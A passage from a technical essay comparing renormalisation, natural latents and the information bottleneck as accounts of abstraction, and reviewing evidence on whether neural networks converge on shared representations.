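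for every change δ confined to the details that a description leaves out. An auditor could then ignore those details, knowing that nothing hidden in them could change X by more than ε.

Nobody has shown this for a real network. Greenspan and colleagues expect such proofs to work first in toy models under restricted conditions, and say the bounds may weaken in more realistic settings. They would also accept a weaker, probabilistic bound as a starting point. They propose to build a toy model in which the right scales are known, and then a general tool for real networks.

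Experiments with parameter decomposition suggest that a worst-case guarantee will be hard to get. Bushnaq and colleagues' language model performed fairly well when they shrank supposedly unneeded pieces at random, but not when they searched for the most damaging combination. Their method wasn't based on renormalisation, so another decomposition might do better. Still, stability under random changes is poor evidence for a bound that must hold for every change.

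Greenspan and colleagues also list ways the approach could fail. Researchers might choose a scale that doesn't match the network's own hierarchy, or set the cutoff at the wrong level of detail. A feature might also be dangerously irrelevant, the physicists' term for something that shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour.

### Two starting points

| | Renormalisation | Information at a distance and natural latents |
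|---|---|---|
| What is given | A scale, a notion of which parts are close together, and the couplings between them | A joint distribution over chosen observables |
| What counts as relevant | Parameters whose effects grow as the description gets coarser | Information that distant or separate observables share |
| What is guaranteed | In suitable physical systems, small details have limited effects at large scales. There is no such result for real networks | Every mediator determines a natural latent, to within a stated error |
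| What the analyst must choose | A coarse-graining rule, a cutoff and the measurements to preserve | How to divide the world into observables, and how much error to accept |
| What researchers have tested | Many physical systems, and simple or very wide networks | Mostly simulations and worked examples, with few tests in networks |

Wentworth's early work is closer than natural latents to the definitions that begin from physics in what it takes as given. In the slides for his *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, each variable comes with a set of "nearby" variables, so he too assumed some notion of locality. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables of a natural latent as separated in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't require this.

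### The information bottleneck

One way to combine the approaches is to let distant parts of a system determine which details to keep. Let V be a region that we want to summarise and E its distant environment, with a buffer between them that we ignore. The information bottleneck is the method of choosing a summary T of V that minimises

I(V;T) − β · I(T;E).

The first term is the amount of information the summary keeps about the region, which we want to be small, and the second is the amount it carries about the environment, which we want to be large. The number β sets their relative weight. The method works for any pair of variables, so E could be the transcript of a speech and V the recording.

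In the Ising chain with K = 1, let V be one spin and E the spin ten steps away. A summary of V can provide at most (tanh 1)^20, or 0.43%, as much information about E as it retains about V, so it's best to keep nothing until β is greater than about 232. Wentworth's first definition has no β. It requires the summary to keep all of V's information about E, so we would have to store the whole spin, a full bit, to keep 0.003 bits of information about E.

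As β increases, the best summary gains new features suddenly, one at a time. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, asked whether the first features to appear are the ones physicists call relevant. They studied systems on a long cylinder, where V and E are sections separated by a thick buffer. They proved that when a useful summary first appears, it depends on V only through the most relevant quantity in the renormalisation sense.

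We can see why from how fast correlations fall with distance. At a critical point, the correlation between a quantity in two places is proportional to

r^(−2Δ),

where r is the distance and Δ is the quantity's scaling dimension. A lower scaling dimension makes a quantity more relevant. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy. If we move a hundred times further away, the correlation of the magnetisation falls to about a third of its previous value, while that of the energy falls to a ten-thousandth. Someone far away therefore learns about the magnetisation and almost nothing else.

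Gordon and colleagues checked their result numerically on this model, using a cylinder only three sites around. Below the predicted value of β, the summary was random. Above it, the summary followed the magnetisation at the region's edge, as the theory predicts. The proof assumes that interactions are short-range, that the buffer is much longer than the distance around the cylinder, and that a field theory describes the system. These assumptions are reasonable for a magnet, but they may not hold for a neural network or its training data.

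A closely related method fixes the number of values a summary can take and looks for the most informative one, instead of setting a trade-off between compression and information. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (Kline and Palmer, 2021) cites its success on the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid. A neural network found the right large-scale variables there, even though they look nothing like individual dominoes.

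Greenspan and colleagues describe an earlier, less successful attempt to connect learning with renormalisation. In 2014, Mehta and Schwab argued that restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of neural network, carry out renormalisation as they learn. Later work suggested that, without further assumptions, these networks don't always find the large-scale features that physicists look for, so a network may compress its data without renormalising it.

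### A scale without space

Kline and Palmer found a more exact correspondence for variables with a joint Gaussian distribution. If we compress the data with one value of β and then compress the result with another, the outcome is as good as a single compression. They define

b = β / (β − 1),

and show that these numbers multiply when we apply one compression after another. For example, β = 2 gives b = 2, and two such compressions give b = 4, the same as one compression with β = 4/3. In physics, the factors by which we rescale length multiply in the same way. Here, though, b comes only from information theory, and the variables needn't be arranged in space.

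The analyst normally still has to order the variables from fine to coarse before renormalising, whereas the information bottleneck requires the analyst to choose a target, which is what the summary should be informative about. Kline and Palmer show that, for Gaussian variables, choosing this target is equivalent to choosing how a certain kind of renormalisation separates coarse details from fine ones. In a neural network the target could be the output, so "coarse" would mean whatever matters most for the output. But the Gaussian case leaves out most of the interesting behaviour near critical points, and the result applies only to methods that blur fine details gradually, not to the many standard methods that cut them off sharply.

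We can also define relevance by what an observer can distinguish. In *The renormalisation group via statistical inference* (2014), two states are equivalent for an observer if all the relevant observables have the same average in both. For statistical models, Greenspan and colleagues describe a similar method that discards directions in parameter space that the data can't resolve. Researchers have used this method to simplify a toy autoencoder.

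### Screening off across scales

Renormalisation and natural latents also share a condition. Greenspan and colleagues want coarse-graining to satisfy hierarchical conditional independence, meaning that the fine details in one region should be approximately independent of distant regions, given the coarse variables. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the coarse variables should be an approximate mediator.

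Among five neighbouring spins in the chain with K = 1, the two end spins share 0.083 bits. Suppose a single block spin replaces the middle three and takes their majority value. Given the block spin, the end spins share only 0.001 bits, so it is a very good mediator between them. But it is a poor redund, because seeing one end spin leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the block spin.

This matters for translating between one physicist's concepts and another's. If another physicist keeps the middle spin instead of the majority, the two have almost the same concept, because the middle spin is an exact mediator and agrees with the majority 98.6% of the time. The theorem about mediators and redunds can't guarantee this, because it allows up to 1.44 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a variable with two values can have at most 1 bit.

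A two-dimensional magnet behaves differently when it is cold enough for most of its spins to line up. We can then tell from any large patch whether the magnet as a whole points up or down, and distant patches are nearly independent once we know this direction. The direction is therefore an approximate natural latent. Under renormalisation, the magnet flows towards the fixed point where all the spins point the same way. At the critical point between the two phases, patches share information at every scale, so a single latent with two values is unlikely to be enough.

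### What each approach can say against the other

Greenspan and colleagues say that current interpretability tools can't guarantee anything about what they miss. The same complaint applies to natural latents, because errors measured in bits are averages. Suppose a network behaves dangerously on one input in a million, and our description leaves out the variable that triggers this. The missing variable has an entropy of only 0.00002 bits, so leaving it out is a tiny error by the standards of natural latents, but it could be the error an auditor most needs to know about.

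Renormalisation doesn't automatically avoid this problem. If X is an average over ordinary inputs, a bound on changes in X also gives little information about rare ones. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the choice of X, which is why Greenspan and colleagues stress choosing measurements that would reveal the behaviour we are worried about.

They also argue that a theory of renormalisation would add a scale and a path from each level of description to the next. A natural latent has neither, because it is defined for one fixed set of observables. Condensation arranges its latents in a hierarchy but gives no rule for deriving one level from another.

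An obvious objection to starting from physics is that neural networks lack what makes renormalisation work so well there. Spins sit at fixed positions and interact mostly with their neighbours, whereas the neurons within a layer have no natural distance between them. *Renormalization Redux* lists at least three scales that might matter (the network's width, its depth and a scale in the data) and says their relationship in real networks is unclear. It also leaves open what would count as a local interaction or a natural cutoff. The definition of a natural latent doesn't need any of these, but someone still has to divide the data into observables, which may be just as difficult in a network.

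A reader of *Renormalization Redux* raised another problem. Suppose we had chemical measurements from every small piece of a tiger, with the pieces shuffled, and wanted to understand how the tiger behaves. Physics might give us its overall temperature and energy, but perhaps not its cells and tissues. Methods that average over many similar parts, like the molecules of a gas, may fail on a system whose parts do different jobs, and a trained network could be such a system.

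The post's authors replied that physicists already deal with uneven materials such as metals with impurities. They work out a theory of the regular metal, treat the nearest few impurities individually and average over the distant ones. Similarly, researchers might explain a network's behaviour with a few circuits and treat everything else as a renormalised background. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that only a few circuits matter for each behaviour. The closing-bracket example from parameter decomposition suggests that this won't always be true.

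## Do different minds and networks in fact arrive at the same abstractions?

Even if the world has natural abstractions, networks may not learn them. Researchers have compared many networks, and some with human brains and human judgements, but hardly anyone has checked whether what the networks share is a natural latent or meets any other definition given so far. A positive answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, because two networks could closely resemble each other and still represent the world very differently from us, or share our categories even though those categories satisfy no formal definition.

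### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which in this analogy are images and text.

One way to compare two networks is to check which inputs each one treats as similar. A network assigns each input a list of numbers, called an embedding. In one test, a vision model embeds 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and a language model embeds their captions. Each picture-caption pair then has two lists of its ten nearest neighbours, one from each model's embeddings. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs. Identical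 lists give a score of 1, and unrelated models get about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, but the highest similarity score was only 0.16. They leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that solved more tasks were more alike.

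Two networks can share an abstraction completely and still score 0.16 or lower. Suppose two models sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 equal categories, but arrange the items within each category independently. Each item shares its category with 63 others, so its two lists of ten neighbours have 10/63, or 16%, in common on average. With only two categories, perfect agreement about them would give a score of just 0.02.

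Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world. Events happen one after another, and a camera and a writer each record every event with a symbol of its own. A network learns to distinguish pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data and a large enough network, the similarity it assigns to records a and b approaches

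log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant. This is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, and its average is the ordinary mutual information. For the two noisy copies of a coin toss, it's 0.71 bits when the copies agree and −1.47 bits when they differ, which averages to 0.32 bits. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, so these probabilities are the same for both kinds of record, and the two networks end up with the same similarities.

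Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the information shared by picture and caption limits how well the models can agree. Consistent with this, they found higher scores when captions were more detailed. But even in the idealised world, the argument determines only the similarities between records. We could rotate all of one network's embeddings without changing any similarity, so the argument doesn't identify particular directions, or any other variables, as the shared abstractions.

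### Similarity by chance

Some other measures give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the similarities of all pairs of items in one network with those in another. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why it gives higher scores to wide networks. In a finite sample, every neuron in one network has a small accidental correlation with every neuron in the other. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel.

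Two networks of d neurons that produce only independent Gaussian noise have a CKA score of about d/(n+d) on n items, which is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as items. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues examined, the ratio of neurons to items ranged from 0.19 to 8, so noise would score between 0.16 and 0.89. Real activations are less spread out than this noise, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but wider networks would still score higher even if they were no more alike.

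Deeper networks are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They repeat the entire comparison many times with different shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and find the threshold c that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

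(observed score − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the observed score is below c. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and asked how closely similarity tracked the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of embeddings can be rotated onto another) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
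| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour score hardly changes because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the width of the network. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mixes up two distinctions. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and counts the links that the two trees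 share. This overlap also survived calibration and generally rose with the size and ability of the models.

However, much of the tree reflects local structure, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. Agreement about close neighbours could therefore explain a good part of the overlap.

You et al. then gave each shared link a lower weight if the networks disagreed about its length. The trend weakened as they made this penalty stricter. But at their middle setting, a 1% disagreement cuts the weight to 0.37, and a 10% disagreement cuts it to less than 0.0001. Few people would expect two networks to agree that closely, so the weaker trend at stricter settings doesn't rule out rough agreement about distances.

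### What happens with millions of items

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large enough collection, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose, so the two models disagree even though both choices are reasonable.

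When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the similarity score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores between two models of the same kind of data stayed stable. The score between images and text also stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of the items. They conclude that image and text models represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close the gap. They also found that similarity to vision models rises with language ability but levels off for recent models.

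The fall is weaker evidence against natural abstractions than it looks. If we again assume equal-sized categories with independent arrangements inside them, a score of 0.135 among 1,024 items corresponds to about 14 categories, while 0.008 among 15 million corresponds to about 12,000. Real categories vary in size, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but models could agree on thousands of categories and still get the lower score. Abstractions are supposed to leave out detail, so Wentworth's hypothesis would roughly predict that two networks with such different data agree on "car" but not on what makes two cars similar. The result is much stronger evidence against the view that image and text models converge on one complete representation.

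### Translating between embeddings

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of evidence in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They built a translator that converts one text model's embeddings into another's through a shared intermediate space, without training it on any text embedded by both models. The translations had high cosine similarity to the target model's own embeddings, even when the two models differed in architecture, size and training data.

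Such a translation is possible only if the two sets of embeddings have similar and fairly irregular shapes. Suppose one model places three texts at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and another model places them on a rotated copy. We can match the corners by the lengths of the sides, without knowing which text is which. We couldn't do this with an equilateral triangle, because all its sides are the same length.

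This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score. It's also less open to the objection that a flexible map, rather than the network, supplies the structure, because the training data never include the correct output for any text. It doesn't contradict the poor agreement about distances between images and captions, since all these models embed text. It also doesn't identify separate concepts, because a translator that converts whole embeddings may succeed even if no one can say which part of an embedding stands for "animal".

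### Shared data and spurious agreement

Shuffling captions removes agreement that arises by chance, but not agreement that comes from shared training data. Two models trained on photographs and texts that people posted on the same websites may get a high calibrated score because they learned the same human habits. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias: researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware, so AI models could look alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

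Two philosophical critiques accept much of the measured similarity but not the conclusion about reality drawn from it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that unless the platonic representation hypothesis adopts a stricter criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake spurious correlations, which multiply as models grow, for a shared grasp of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that embeddings share a semantic structure, but sees no motivation for inferring an underlying platonic reality from it.

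### Do networks resemble people?

Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text represent the distances between colours much as people perceive them. They found similar distances by counting which colours occur near each other in photographs. But people wrote the texts and took the photographs, so the models may have learned human colour perception from the data.

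*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity, images and text as projections of the same reality. If brains and models both approach an ideal representation, the factors that make models more alike, such as scale and competence, should also make them more like brains. The prediction is sensible, but a positive result wouldn't show that the models had learned human concepts, since the similarity might lie in low-level features such as edges. Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of similarity measure can change which models seem most like the brain.

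One known difference is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while image classifiers trained on a standard set of photographs rely more on texture. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that people learn from moving scenes, and that these networks' architecture favours repeated patterns. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that a system's senses and architecture affect which abstractions it learns.

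### Looking for natural latents directly

None of these studies computes a natural latent. The translation guarantee assumes that two agents agree on the probabilities of the same observables, and similarity scores don't test that assumption. An image model and a text model don't predict the same observables.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests a more direct test: searching a dataset for three variables that each mediate between the other two. For variables X1, X2 and L, these three mediation conditions are exactly the conditions for L to be a stochastic natural latent. Any of the three variables can serve as the latent, so we don't have to guess at an unobserved one.

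The table applies the test to some simple cases. By symmetry, it makes no difference which two variables we compare.

| Three variables | Information any two share | What they still share once we know the third |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a coin toss, each wrong 1% of the time | 0.86 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Copies of a coin toss, each wrong 10% of the time | 0.32 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Three unrelated coin tosses | 0 | 0 |
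| Two coin tosses and their XOR | 0 | 1 bit |

The accurate copies pass, and the XOR fails. The unrelated tosses also pass, so a search has to require that the variables share substantial information. In a network, the search would also have to exclude cases where three layers carry the same number forward. A thousand variables form about 166 million triples, and estimating conditional information from limited data is difficult even for one triple.

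Wentworth and Lorell proposed the test as future work, and there don't seem to be any published results from it. Wentworth's checks on handwritten digits were informal, and Kirchner didn't test whether two good condensations contain the same concepts. So there is very little direct evidence that trained networks share natural latents, though there is good evidence that they share some structure.

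### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

One critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are similar. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't learn "blue", and one with unlimited memory can store every case separately, so it doesn't need to summarise. A system's goals also affect which abstractions it learns, as a small game illustrates.

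The game is played on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white at random, which a player can flip one at a time. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. Both see the whole board and both must use a short program, but A will probably learn the concept "top half" and B the concept "rim". The critic concludes that the hypothesis must require similar senses, environments, limits and goals. With all these conditions, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

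Defenders reply that the hypothesis is about what the environment makes available, and that agents may use different parts of what is available. If A and B play on the same board, A has to predict B's moves, so A will also need the concept "rim". People who are both deaf and blind still learn most of the concepts other people have. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but quickly recognises snow as a distinct kind of thing when they encounter it.

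Defenders also allow exceptions, such as the metre, which is a human convention. Distance is a better candidate for a natural abstraction. They claim that doing without natural abstractions takes far more computation or data, not that it is impossible.

The formal definition supports part of this reply. At the start of the game the pixels are independent, so there is nothing for a natural latent to explain, and "top half" and "rim" come only from the scoring. The two players' perfect boards differ in 18 of the 36 pixels. If we see a finished board without knowing who played, any one of those pixels reveals the player. The pixels are also independent once we know the player, so the player's identity is an exact natural latent over them. The game is consistent with the theory of natural latents, but it shows that the theory leaves out concepts that matter only because of an agent's goals. Those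 could be among the concepts that people most want to find in an AI.

### Human-scale data and the choices in physics

Another critic accepts that current models converge but attributes this to their training data. People photograph things that interest them at the scale of everyday life, and build cameras and microphones to suit human senses. Satellite images and medical scans broaden the data, but they still show the world as human instruments record it. Models trained on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might converge on concepts with no human counterpart. On this view, the similarity among current models is real and useful to interpretability researchers, but it could disappear if training changed.

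This critic also denies that physics provides examples of observer-independent abstractions. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists count its possible states by dividing a continuous space of positions and velocities into cells, but the mechanics of the molecules doesn't determine the size of the cells. Renormalisation involves similar choices. Theories for different scales also don't always join smoothly. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, so physicists need a separate analysis to calculate the actual pattern of fringes.

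The point about cells is weaker than it appears. For a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy and doesn't change which quantities help us predict the gas after its details have scrambled. But we still have to choose how long to wait and which parts of the gas to treat as observables. We saw with slowly changing bits that a different waiting time can change the best summary. So natural latents are objective only once we have made these choices.

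The argument about data is harder to answer, because nearly all the evidence for convergence comes from models trained on human material. Huh and colleagues expect that as models take on more tasks, fewer representations will work for all of them. That may be true, but people choose those tasks, as well as the data.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

The hypothesis is hard to refute if its defenders can attribute every disagreement to different senses, data, goals or computing power. They would need to predict in advance which abstractions a given group of systems will share, and how closely.

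It's a theorem that a mediator determines every natural latent over the same observables, so no experiment can refute that part of the theory. Experiments should test whether networks store natural latents in a form that they use, which the theorem leaves open. Researchers could first find an approximate natural latent in a dataset, then train networks with different architectures and goals on that data, and swap activations to see whether the networks use the latent.

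The hypothesis would be less plausible if capable networks regularly predicted just as well using other variables, without needing more computation or data. It would also be less plausible if the networks used a continuum of slightly different variables, like the arbitrary mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature, because the hypothesis predicts a roughly discrete set. The most informative test would use measurements that people hadn't chosen to suit their own interests, although no dataset is entirely free of such choices. A single network that ignored a natural latent would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis allows exceptions, so researchers would have to state beforehand how many exceptions are too many.
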